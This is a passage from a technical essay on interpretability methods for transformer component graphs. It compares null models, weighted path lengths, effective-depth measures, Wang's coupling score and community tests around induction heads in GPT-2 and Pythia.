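This can be far too strict for a sparse circuit. A model with the shape of Pythia-1.4b has 1,201 such groups, but its copying circuits have only about 2,250 edges, so the null would fix more than one count for every two edges. Copying often relies on a head in one layer that feeds particular heads in a later one. If training put two edges between those layers, every random graph would also have two edges there. A coarser version could fix the counts for each layer separation instead of each pair of layers. It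 would need only 92 numbers for the links among heads and MLPs, and it would still account for banding.

In *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis*, Kopel (2026) studied an imaginary walker that moves from neuron to neuron along the synapses of a male fruit fly. The walker's position depends on its starting point for a long time, partly because small groups of neurons have few ways out. In an exploratory analysis, random networks that kept the wiring between cell types reproduced this slow behaviour. Cell-type wiring is therefore enough to explain it, but that wiring is itself part of the fly's biology. Similarly, the layer-to-layer counts of a trained model can reflect its training, because training can change them within the limits set by the architecture.

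If the edges have strengths, we can also shuffle those within each group. Suppose four edges from layer 3 to layer 7 have strengths of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. After shuffling, the group still has one strong edge, but it may join a different pair of heads. If we then delete every edge below 0.5, one randomly placed edge remains. If we ignore the strengths of the remaining edges, this is the same null as fixing the number of edges per group, so shuffling adds something only when the statistic uses the strengths. Shuffling also changes nothing in a group with a single edge, such as the one from one MLP to another.

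### Shuffling the data instead of the edges

None of these null models is right for graphs whose edges represent similar activity. Edge swapping destroys the triangles that correlations form automatically, so the real graph seems unusually clustered by comparison. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) recommends null models that respect the constraints on correlations, so that the random graphs are highly clustered too.

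The options include the three null models that Hosseini and Kesler tried on data from leukaemia survivors and healthy controls. They built their graphs from correlations between the volumes of 90 brain regions. For the first null model, they swapped edges in the graphs. For the second, they generated random matrices whose correlations had a similar distribution to the real ones. For the third, they shuffled the volumes within each person's data and recalculated the correlations.

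Both groups had an index above 1 with every null, but it was below 1.2 with the random matrices. The healthy controls had higher clustering than the survivors relative to all three nulls, but only edge swapping, the unsuitable null, made the difference statistically significant (p = 0.046). The difference wasn't significant with the random matrices (p = 0.15) or the shuffled data (p = 0.37), or in the clustering values before any comparison with random graphs (p = 0.16).

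Hosseini and Kesler don't consider any of the three ideal. The random matrices don't preserve degrees, so they are less suitable for comparing path lengths. Shuffled data have a different distribution of correlations from the real data, which changes how many triangles arise automatically.

For attention heads, we could record each head's activity on 400 puzzles and then shuffle the puzzle order separately for each head. Each head would keep the same activity vectors, but they would no longer be matched by puzzle across heads. We would then recalculate the similarities, keep the same share of edges, and measure C and E again.

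This would show how much similarity arises by chance, which can be a lot when heads use many directions. If two unrelated heads each vary along 60 directions, a search for matching directions will always find some. With 400 puzzles, the squared correlations would average about 60/400 = 0.15, or a typical correlation of nearly 0.4.

But shuffling also removes the similarity that heads in neighbouring layers have because they share a running sum. To keep that similarity, we need a null whose graphs still come from running the model.

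### An untrained model as the null

The most direct way to find out what the architecture produces is to run the same model with random weights on the same texts and build the graph in the same way, as Fernando and Guitchounts did for OLMo. This graph includes the effects of the residual stream, the order of the layers, the similarity measure and the threshold.

Researchers should use several untrained models, because a single one can't show how much the result varies with the random starting weights. Hlinka and colleagues did something similar with their simulated networks, using 20 random sets of connections for each setting. In most settings, all 20 gave a σ above 1.

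Some methods, such as ACDC, don't transfer easily to untrained models. ACDC deletes an edge if doing so hardly changes the model's answer, but an untrained model can't do the copying task. With the same threshold as the trained model, the untrained model could lose almost all its edges, and the two graphs would differ mainly in density. It would be fairer to rank the edges by their effect and keep the same number in both models.

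A difference from the untrained model shows that training changed the graph, but not how. The weights may simply have grown, so that some layers now add much more to the residual stream than others. To check this, we could shuffle the individual parameters within each matrix of the trained model and run it again. The parameters would keep the sizes they reached in training but lose their arrangement. (Rotating the weight matrices at random is a related option for statistics calculated from the weights.)

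The choice of which graphs to randomise also matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, turned 62,480 attention heads from 151 transformer models into graphs of token positions and compared them with networks in the human brain. The heads' graphs were more similar to the real brain networks than to randomised versions that kept the density or degrees. This suggests that the resemblance depends on more than the brain networks' degrees. However, randomising the brain graphs can't show whether the attention heads acquired their structure through training. Testing that would require a comparison with untrained heads.

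### Choosing a null for the question

| Question | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| Does the graph have more triangles or shorter paths than its number of edges implies? | Equal density |
| Do hubs account for the difference? | Equal degrees, with order preserved for one-way edges |
| Do layer banding and component types account for it? | Equal edge counts for each layer separation or pair of layers |
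| Does it matter which links within a group are strong? | Strengths shuffled within groups |
| Do similar heads cluster more than unrelated activity would? | Shuffled data, or random matrices with similar correlations |
| Did training produce the structure? | Untrained models of the same shape |

An ordinary swap is never the best choice for one-way edges between components, because adding the order condition takes almost no extra work. The other choices depend on the claim being tested. If σ is 4 against random graphs with the same density but 1 against random graphs with the same degrees, hubs explain the clustering. Testing whether training created the hubs also requires a comparison with the untrained model.

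Most of these nulls change along with the graph, which complicates studies that follow a model through training. Suppose training gradually concentrates a model's edges on a few heads. Clustering rises, but it rises almost as much in random graphs with the same degrees, so the index could stay near 1. With an equal-density null, the index would rise steadily. Publishing C, L and their random values separately at each checkpoint would show whether the graph changed, the null changed, or both.

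## Do weighted paths say more than counted steps?

So far, we have measured path length by counting edges, so a direct link that carries almost nothing shortens a path as much as a strong one. In GPT-2 small with random weights, a typical link scores only about 0.036 on Wang's alignment scale from 0 to 1, so a route through two strong links could carry more than a typical direct link.

Weighted paths account for differences in link strength by treating strong links as short and weak links as long. Training changes the strengths but not which links are eligible, so weighted path lengths could reflect effects of training that step counts can't. But there are several ways to convert strength into length, and the choice can change which route is shortest.

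### Turning strengths into lengths

Suppose one component writes information that another reads, with a direct link of strength 0.35 and an indirect path through a middle component, whose links have strengths 0.8 and 0.5. Two common ways to convert a link's strength w into a length are 1/w and −ln w.

| Route | Length with 1/w | Length with −ln w |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Through the middle component | 3.25 | 0.92 |

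The direct link is shorter with the reciprocal, and the indirect route is shorter with the logarithm.

In a transformer, the strength of a link is usually a gain, the amount by which the reader changes when the writer changes by one unit. Gains multiply along a route, so the indirect route passes on 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a change, slightly more than the direct link's 0.35. For gains, −ln w is the right choice of length because the logarithm turns products into sums, so the route with the largest product is always the shortest.

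Using the reciprocal of a link's strength as its length works well when strength measures speed. If a link passes 0.5 units per second, one unit takes two seconds, and the times add up along a route. The reciprocal can mislead when strength is a gain, because gains multiply along a path. Five links with a gain of 0.5 each have a total length of 10, the same as one link with a gain of 0.1, but together they pass on only about 0.03 of the signal.

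The logarithm has a weakness too, because its result depends on the scale of the weights. If we halve all three gains in the example, the direct link passes on 0.175 and the indirect route only 0.1, so the direct link becomes shorter. With the reciprocal, halving the gains doubles every length and keeps the order the same. The logarithm is therefore suitable only for real gains, not scores on an arbitrary scale. Even then, if training strengthened every link by the same factor, the shortest routes could come to include more steps without any change in how the model is organised.

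Some components amplify what they receive. Because length is the negative logarithm of gain, a component with a gain of 2 has a length of −0.69 and shortens the route. We can still find the shortest path by working through the components in order, because a transformer has no loops. But global efficiency divides one by the distance, so it is undefined if the shortest route has gains of 2 and 0.5, which give a distance of zero.

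The same thing happens if the nodes are states of the residual stream. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* shows that the effect of an early state on a later one includes an unaltered copy of the early state, with a gain of 1. If we draw the copy as a separate edge, that edge has length −ln 1 = 0. The distance from the early state to any later one is then at most zero, before and after training.

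Negative gains have no real logarithm, so path lengths are usually computed from absolute values. Suppose the second indirect link has a gain of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The indirect route then contributes −0.4 instead of 0.4, and adding the direct link's 0.35 gives a total effect of −0.05 instead of 0.75. The shortest path has a length of 0.92 in both cases.

Opposing routes do occur in trained models. The blog post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* examines how GPT-2 Small continues the text "Copyright (C". The post splits each layer's residual stream into interpretable features, sets each feature to zero in turn, and records the signed effect on the next layer's features. The strongest effects form four separate graphs. Two features in the last layer are pushed strongly up in one graph and strongly down in another.

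None of the four graphs connects to the embedding, probably because attention brought in the information from other words. The weighted distance from the embedding to the output is therefore undefined once weak edges are removed, even though the model's eligible graph has a direct edge between them.

### Weighing every route

The shortest path leaves out every other route, even if the others together carry most of the effect. We can include them by expanding the residual connections. With two blocks, a small change in the input reaches the output along four routes: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. With n blocks there are 2^n routes.

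Suppose each block has a gain of r relative to the skip connection around it, and the contributions of all routes point the same way. A route through k blocks then has a weight of r^k. The total weight is

(1 + r)^n = 1 + n·r + (n(n − 1)/2)·r² + … + r^n

At each block, the weight divides between the skip connection and the block in the ratio 1 to r, so a share r/(1 + r) goes through the block. The weighted mean route length is therefore

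n·r/(1 + r)

With 24 blocks and r = 0.1, the weighted mean route length is 24 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 2.2 blocks. If we counted all routes equally, the mean would be 12. Routes through four blocks or fewer make up less than 0.1% of all routes but have 94% of the weight.

The mean of 2.2 blocks assumes that all contributions point the same way. If they are perpendicular, which is closer to the truth for random weights, their squared lengths add. Each block's share is then r²/(1 + r²), and the mean falls to 0.24 blocks. So before comparing two weighted route lengths, we need to know how the researchers combined the routes.

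In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) measured path weights in an image-recognition network with 54 blocks. They repeatedly chose k blocks at random and sent the gradient, the signal used to adjust the network's parameters, backwards through only those blocks, bypassing the rest. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

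More than 95% of the routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But when Veit and colleagues multiplied the number of routes of each length by their average gradient, they found that almost all of the gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which are only 0.45% of all routes. The formula above gives nearly the same range when r is about 0.26.

Veit and colleagues tested whether the longer routes were needed by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that most routes passed through about 11 or 12 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their gradient measurement ignores cancellation because it adds gradient sizes without regard to direction. It also used small images and a network without attention, so the numbers don't carry over to language models.

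*The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) also studies image networks but gives every route the same weight. Its "effective depth" is the mean number of transformations over all routes. The wiring alone determines this number, so training does not change it.

### Effective depth in language models

Several recent studies define the "effective depth" of language models in very different ways. Of these, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) come closest to weighing routes in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They examined Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, as it worked on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the outputs of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' outputs much less, but affected the model's predictions about as much. The later layers seem to contribute to the prediction mostly independently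 of each other, along short routes.

In measurements of layers' direct effects on each other, only a few pairs of layers had strong effects on later words in the text, and these pairs weren't necessarily close together. Counting steps would miss this pattern because every pair is linked in the eligible graph. The model didn't rely more on its later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that needed more steps of reasoning.

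The architecture explains part of the difference between the two halves. Csordás and colleagues point out that, before training, every attention block and MLP is expected to add a vector of the same length, while the running sum keeps growing. Later layers therefore start with smaller relative contributions. But if the vectors point in random directions, the sum's length grows with the square root of depth, and the relative contribution should fall by only about 1% from layer 40 to layer 41. In the trained model, it drops sharply around the middle, so that drop must come from training.

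Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turn it by almost a right angle. Most of the others turn it by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees), which corresponds to adding a vector a little less than half as long as the stream. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

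If we use r = 0.45 for all 24 layers, the weighted mean route length is 7.4 layers. A model with twice as many layers and half the r in each would have a mean of only 8.8. If the contributions are perpendicular, the same change would lower the mean from 4.0 to 2.3. This fits the conclusion of Liu and colleagues that most layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, instead of building on each other's results.

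The estimate is rough because the size of a layer's output isn't the same as its gain. A layer that adds the same large vector to every text can change the stream's direction a lot while passing on no information about its input. Measuring r properly requires changing the layer's input and recording how much its output changes.

Other definitions of effective depth have little to do with routes. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, look for the layer where a model stops adding new information and starts refining its answer. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on a test of everyday language understanding, they place this transition at layer 43, 60 or 61, depending on the criterion. By one of these criteria, the transition in a smaller model comes at layer 20 or 24 on two sets of questions, but at layer 1 on a third. Hu and colleagues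 acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

By contrast, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report an effective depth of only 1.34 for Qwen3.5-27B, another 64-layer model. They score how similar the stream is after any two layers, from 0 to 1. Their effective depth equals one divided by the average score over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself. It would be 64 if the stream were completely different after each layer, and 1 if it were always the same.

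A model can have a value this low even if it uses every layer. If each layer adds a vector of the same size in a new direction, the states after i and j layers (with i smaller than j) share i of the j terms, so their similarity is i/j. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of 2n/(n + 1) for n layers, which is below 2. In 15 of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues tested, the value was lower than this formula gives, mainly because different layers add similar vectors.

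They also compared trained models with untrained ones. The ratio of effective depth to number of layers never differed by more than 0.018, and they conclude that architecture and initial weights largely determine its order of magnitude. This is true, but dividing by the number of layers makes the differences look small. For the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, the published ratios of 0.063 before training and 0.045 after it correspond to effective depths of 1.51 and 1.08, so the average similarity between layers rose from 0.66 to 0.93.

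In Llama-3.1-8B the change went the other way, with average similarity falling from about 0.89 before training to 0.68 after. The OLMo-2-13B values were almost identical before and after training. Gahtan and colleagues repeated the untrained measurement with five sets of random weights for seven of the models, and each model's trained value fell outside the range of its untrained values. Training changes effective depth, but not in a consistent direction.

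Effective depth can also keep changing during training. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 44% below the reference value of 2n/(n + 1) after 2 billion tokens and 26% below after 300 billion, although the eligible graph stayed the same. But average similarity isn't a path length, and a measure based on shortest paths had a correlation of only 0.65 with the researchers' ratio for the same models.

### Path lengths in attribution graphs

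In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated a weighted path length directly. Their attribution graphs show how a model arrives at the next word for a single prompt. Most nodes are transcoder features, like those Deng and Jin studied in Gemma 3. Other nodes represent the words of the prompt, the possible next words, and the transcoders' errors. An edge's strength is the source node's activity multiplied by its gain to the target node.

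To combine all routes, the analysis takes the absolute value of each edge weight, then rescales the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. This makes each weight the edge's share of what its target node receives, so no weight exceeds 1 and the weights along a route can be multiplied. The average path length is the mean number of edges on routes from the prompt to the next word, with each route weighted by the product of its edge weights.

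In the triangle from earlier, suppose the writer's activity is 1. The middle component's activity is then 0.8. The reader receives 0.35 directly (47% of its input) and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the middle component (53%). The average path length is 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 2 = 1.53. If the indirect contribution is −0.4 instead, the result depends on how we remove the sign. Taking absolute values gives 1.53 again, but setting negative edges to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, gives 1.

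When the researchers suppressed a feature, its influence through all routes, including indirect ones, predicted the effect on the model's output much better than its direct edges alone did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that weighted routes describe something real in the model.

The length of the routes is less reliable because it depends on the type of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder reproduces one MLP, so its features write only to their own layer, while features in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to all later layers. With 10 million features each, per-layer transcoders gave an average path length of 3.7 and cross-layer transcoders gave 2.3.

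One prompt is an analogy in which Copenhagen must be matched to Denmark, as Zagreb is to Croatia. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, and if the layers only repeat the same information, little is lost. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

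The training of cross-layer transcoders also favours short paths. It penalises each active feature according to the length of all the vectors the feature writes, concatenated into one. Four vectors of equal length, one per layer, are together only twice as long as a single one. One early feature that writes to four layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty than four features that write to one layer each, even if the model computes the result in several steps.

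The two averages also cover different shares of the computation, because they leave out routes that trace back to a transcoder error instead of the prompt. In tests on ordinary text, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt with cross-layer transcoders, but only 37% with per-layer ones. Longer routes have more chances to run into an error, so both averages are probably too low, and the per-layer average may be further off.

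Neither number can be compared with path lengths in component graphs, because attention heads aren't nodes in an attribution graph. A route that passes through two heads and no MLP counts as a single step there.

### What can differ from an untrained copy

Training can add steps to the strongest route between two components while making it stronger, which is the opposite of building a shortcut. In an untrained GPT-2 small, nearly all alignment scores are close to 0.036. If we treat these scores as gains, a two-step route has a gain of only about 0.001, so the direct link is strongest. If training raises both links in one of these routes to 0.2, their product is 0.04, which exceeds the direct link's 0.036, and the strongest route now has two steps.

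The weighted mean over all routes also has a starting value that depends on the architecture. Suppose an untrained model has 24 blocks, and each adds a vector in a random direction with the same length as the embedding. After the first block, its output is one of two equal terms in the stream, so half of the weight passes through it. The share is one third for the second block and 1/25 for the last. The 24 shares add up to 2.8, which is the weighted mean number of blocks per route. A trained model with a mean of 2.8 would be no different from the untrained one by this measure, even though 2.8 is small compared with 24.

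| Measure | Can training change it? | Untrained value |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps from embedding to output | No | 1 |
| Mean route length, all routes equal | No | 12 of 24 blocks |
| Steps on the strongest route | Yes | 1, if all links are about equally weak |
| Mean route length, weighted by gain | Yes | about 2.8 of 24 blocks in the example above |
| Effective depth from similarity | Yes | 1.51 for Qwen3.5-2B |
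| Average path length in attribution graphs | Yes | depends on the transcoder |

Attribution graphs are the hardest to compare because an untrained model needs its own transcoder. Even if both transcoders have the same type and number of features, one may reproduce its model better than the other, and that alone would make the path lengths differ. Measuring gains directly on the components avoids this problem.

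A difference in gains still doesn't show that training reorganised the model. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 in all 24 blocks raises the weighted mean path length from 2.2 to 8 blocks without making any block more important relative to the others. Shuffling the trained parameters, as described in the previous section, would help distinguish stronger weights from a new arrangement.

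## Which other statistics reveal what training built?

A weighted path length can change just because training made the weights larger. A statistic that stays the same when every weight is doubled, such as Wang's alignment score, avoids this problem.

Wang used these scores to build a graph of attention heads. Besides path length, we can measure how many layers the links span, whether heads form communities, and which heads have the strongest links. As with path length, the order of the layers produces part of each result before training. Even a clear effect of training may not matter for what the model does, and we can find out only by intervening on the model.

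### A score with a known chance level

Let W be the writer's output matrix and R the reader's input matrix. Wang calls the score C, but C already stands for clustering here, so we will call it κ:

κ = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

The bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. κ is 0 if nothing the writer adds affects the reader. It is 1 only if each uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

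For anything in between, κ² is a weighted average of squared cosines:

κ² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th direction, q_l is the writer's share on its l-th direction, and θ_kl is the angle between them. Suppose a reader responds equally to two perpendicular directions, and a writer puts 80% of its squared weight on the first and 20% on a direction the reader does not respond to. Then κ² = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so κ is about 0.63.

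The chance level of κ² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream, so a typical κ in an untrained GPT-2 small is about 0.036. Wang also derives how much κ² varies from one rotation to the next, so each pair can be given a z-score, the number of standard deviations between its κ² and the chance level.

κ measures selective matching, not how much information gets through. A writer and a reader that both use every direction equally score exactly 1/d, although the reader receives everything the writer adds.

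Each pair of heads gets separate scores for the reader's key, query and value. The table shows the share of pairs that score more than two standard deviations above chance and the share that score more than two below.

| Model | Key, above / below | Query, above / below | Value, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
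| Pythia-160m, step 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |

In the untrained models, 2% to 3% of pairs lie beyond two standard deviations on each side, about what chance would give under a normal distribution. Across seven trained models, 70% to 89% of pairs lie beyond two standard deviations, averaged over the three kinds of link.

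Strong coupling appeared first, within 1,000 steps. Avoidance, Wang's term for pairs whose directions are closer to perpendicular than chance would make them, became common between steps 1,000 and 4,000. It had already begun by step 1,000 in the value links of Pythia-160m. The order was the same in Pythia-2.8B, but Wang couldn't measure that model before training because the file published as its step 0 contains the final weights. It's worth checking for this problem before using a published checkpoint as an untrained baseline.

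These departures from chance are often small, even when they are statistically clear. In GPT-2 small, the link from one head in the fifth layer to another in the ninth has a z-score of 15.7. A κ of 0 would have a z-score of −36 for the same pair, so its κ² is 15.7/36, or 44%, above chance. Its κ is therefore about 0.043, compared with 0.036 by chance. The median z-score among the above-chance key links in GPT-2 small is 16, so this pair is probably not unusual.

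A very small share of individual MLP neuron pairs depart much further from chance, while most stay near it. If neuron directions were random, about 14 of the 623 million eligible pairs in GPT-2 small would have a κ of at least 0.2. Wang found 140,927, including 2,066 with a κ of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activity of these 2,066 pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

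The high share of head pairs above chance could also arise because many heads use the same few directions. All the pairs among those heads would then score above chance, even if no two heads had developed a link of their own. Wang's results suggest that heads do share some directions. Wang pooled the matrices of all heads with those of the embedding and output, found the ten directions that they used most, and picked the two that carried the most information about position compared with word identity.

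Deleting those two directions from GPT-2 small's 768 removed 92.3% of its ability to copy from earlier in the text, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. Across six models, the reduction in copying ranged from 82% to 96%. But the deletion also raised the prediction loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and by 8 to 10 in the three Pythia models. Guessing at random among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11, so in Pythia the deletion damaged much more than the ability to copy.

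For the graph of heads, Wang therefore used a stricter standard than chance. A link counts as an edge only if its score is far above the median for links of the same kind (key, query or value) and the same layer separation. The cutoff is meant to keep false edges below 5%. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links passed, connecting 717 of the 9,504 eligible pairs of heads.

### How far the links reach

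GPT-2 small has 144 × (12 − s) eligible pairs of heads that are s layers apart, which gives 1,584 pairs in neighbouring layers and 144 between the first layer and the last. Of the 9,504 eligible pairs, 4,320 (45%) are at most three layers apart and 5,472 (58%) are at most four layers apart, so the median separation is 4. The mean is 4.33.

The 717 linked pairs of heads are a median of 5 layers apart and a mean of 5.07. About 6% of pairs one to five layers apart are linked, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs at least seven layers apart. Wang concludes that communication between heads is long-range.

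The way Wang selected the edges weakens this conclusion. Suppose pairs in neighbouring layers typically have a κ of 0.050, and pairs ten layers apart have 0.036. A κ of 0.052 would be ordinary for neighbours but exceptional for a distant pair, so only the distant pair might get an edge. The linked shares therefore show at which distances a few pairs stand out from the rest, but heads may be more strongly coupled at other distances.

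Compared with random rotation, the pattern looks more local. Heads in the third to seventh layers are coupled above chance mainly to heads in the next one to three layers. This local coupling is better evidence of learning, because untrained weights shouldn't produce it.

Wang also found that heads in the first two layers mostly broadcast to many later heads, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive. This pattern automatically raises the mean separation above 4.33, so we shouldn't count the long range as separate evidence. Order-preserving swaps can't test the long range either, because they leave the mean unchanged.

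### Are the communities real?

Researchers usually look for communities by maximising modularity, Q, which compares the links inside the groups with the number expected at random:

Q = Σ_s [ m_s/m − (d_s/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, m_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in that group. In the triangle with a tail, we can put nodes 1, 2 and 3 in one group and nodes 4 and 5 in the other. Four of the five edges lie inside a group, and the degrees in the two groups add up to 7 and 3, so Q = 0.8 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.22.

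Wang searched for communities in the largest connected part of the graph, which has 133 heads, ignoring the direction of the links and weighting each link by the number of channels it used (key, query and value). The search found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity (Q) of 0.283.

This score is almost the same as that of a random graph. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that random graphs can have high modularity because there are so many ways to divide them. For example, if a random graph has 200 nodes and each pair has a 2% chance of a link, dividing it at random into seven groups puts about 8 links inside each group, while the best division puts about 36 inside each.

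Their approximation for random graphs with n nodes and an average of k links per node is

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n) · (2/k)^(2/3)

With 133 nodes and 717 links, the formula gives a Q of about 0.27. The comparison is rough, because the formula ignores link weights and allows links within a layer. Still, a Q of 0.283 is not evidence that training organised the heads into communities.

The order of the layers can also affect modularity. *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda, 2015) replaces the usual random graphs with ones that preserve both the order and the degrees of the nodes. The method allows several nodes per layer, so it suits attention heads. The triangle with a tail is the only graph with its order and degrees, so its Q falls from 0.22 to 0, and is 0 for any other division too.

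Speidel and colleagues found that in citation networks and other acyclic graphs, the groups produced by ordinary modularity scored nearly as well on the new measure as groups chosen to maximise it. If the same is true of transformers, correcting for order would change Wang's score more than the membership of the communities.

Community membership is more informative than the score. One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang identified as the strongest induction heads, the kind of copying head also found in the Pythia circuits. The chance of all five landing together would be about 1 in 440 if heads were assigned at random to communities of the same sizes. The five heads stayed together in all ten runs of the search, although other heads sometimes moved. Wang found the communities using only the weights, whereas Huang and colleagues used recorded activity for the community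 scores in their pruning method.

To test the community's function, Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The model can predict only the second half, by copying the first, so the drop in loss between the halves measures how well it copies. Wang then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages, which removes any information specific to the text. As controls, Wang used random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

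| Heads fixed at their average | Number | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Community without those five | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The remaining 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |

We would expect the whole community to matter more than random heads, since it includes the five induction heads. Removing only the other 25 members is a better test, and it reduced the model's copying by 72.9%. Some of the 25 may be weaker induction heads, because Wang counted only the top five. Even so, the weights alone were enough to identify a group of heads that the model depends on for copying.

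The previous-token head shows why a strong link isn't enough to establish importance. It supplies information about the preceding token, which induction heads use to find where to copy from. It is the top-ranked writer to the keys of all five induction heads, yet holding its output fixed reduced the model's copying by only 1.9%. Holding the other 24 heads fixed reduced copying by 13.5%, but holding all 25 fixed reduced it by 72.9%. The previous-token head and the other 24 can apparently compensate for each other, so removing only the head or only the group understates its importance.

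The results for larger models are mixed. In GPT-2 medium, a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for random heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too large a share to call specialised. Still, the model lost 97.1% of its copying without them, and only 2.9% without 443 random heads from outside the community. In GPT-Neo, another model of about GPT-2 small's size, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the community, so the test gave little evidence about the community's role.

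### Strong writers and strong readers

A component's out-strength is the sum of the strengths of its outgoing links, and its in-strength is the same sum for incoming links. Both depend heavily on the component's position in the network. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 145 eligible readers: 132 heads, 12 MLPs and the output. A head in the last layer has only two, the MLP of its own layer and the output. If every link had a κ of 0.036, their out-strengths would be 5.2 and 0.07.

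An untrained model therefore has its strongest writers in the first layer, which is also where Rocchetti found several of the most influential components in trained models. We can correct for position by dividing a component's strength by its number of eligible links, or by comparing the component only with others of the same type in the same layer.

If we count selected edges instead of summing strengths, the number of edges a component can have also depends on the edges of other components. Karrer and Newman derive this limit for ordered graphs. In the triangle with a tail, nodes 4 and 5 have two incoming edges in total. One comes from node 4, so node 3 can have at most one outgoing edge.

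Some of the broadcasting that Wang found remains after correcting for position. The 432 pairs of heads that are ten or eleven layers apart all run from the first two layers to the last two, and 13.4% of them are linked, compared with 7.5% of all eligible pairs. But first-layer heads don't broadcast equally to all later layers. Compared with random rotation, they are weakly coupled to the heads of the second to eighth layers and strongly coupled to those of the last two. Adding up all their links would hide this difference.

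Wang also ranked the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small by the summed squared κ of their links into the five induction heads. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons at their averages removed 19.5% of copying, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m, the figures were 37.1% and 5.1%, though the model also became much worse at ordinary text. Fixing only the top 100 made almost no difference in either model. The ranking therefore identifies neurons that matter as a large group, but doesn't show that any one of them is important.

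Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, calculate a similar score from activity. They record the size of each head's output at every step as a model writes its answer. For each pair of heads, they estimate how much information the two carry only in combination, and how much both carry separately, from one step to the next. A head's score is the first quantity minus the second, averaged over its pairs with all other heads. Early and late heads have the same number of partners, so the average favours neither.

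In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues then removed heads step by step from another model, Gemma3-12B. Accuracy fell most when they started with the highest-scoring heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they started with the lowest-scoring ones. This shows the score is related to function. But if the high-scoring heads in Gemma are also in the middle layers, removing almost any middle-layer heads might have a similar effect. Removing random heads from the same layers, as in Wang's experiments, would be a better control.

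### Do the hubs form a rich club?

A network has a rich club if its best-connected nodes have more links to each other than we would expect. Neuroscientists often test for one in brain networks, but nobody seems to have published such a test for a transformer's component graph. The test could easily find a rich club that has nothing to do with training.

One version of GPT-2 small keeps every edge to or from an MLP, the embedding or the output, but few edges between heads. Its 14 hubs are all linked to each other, as they are in any random graph with the same degrees, so the apparently perfect rich club follows from the degrees alone.

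Layer order can create a rich club even without these hubs. Suppose we keep a random 10% of the eligible edges between the 144 heads. The heads with the most outgoing edges will mostly be in the first two layers, because heads there can write to the most other heads. Among the 24 heads in those layers, the only eligible edges run from the 12 in the first layer to the 12 in the second, so about 14 of 144 eligible edges remain.

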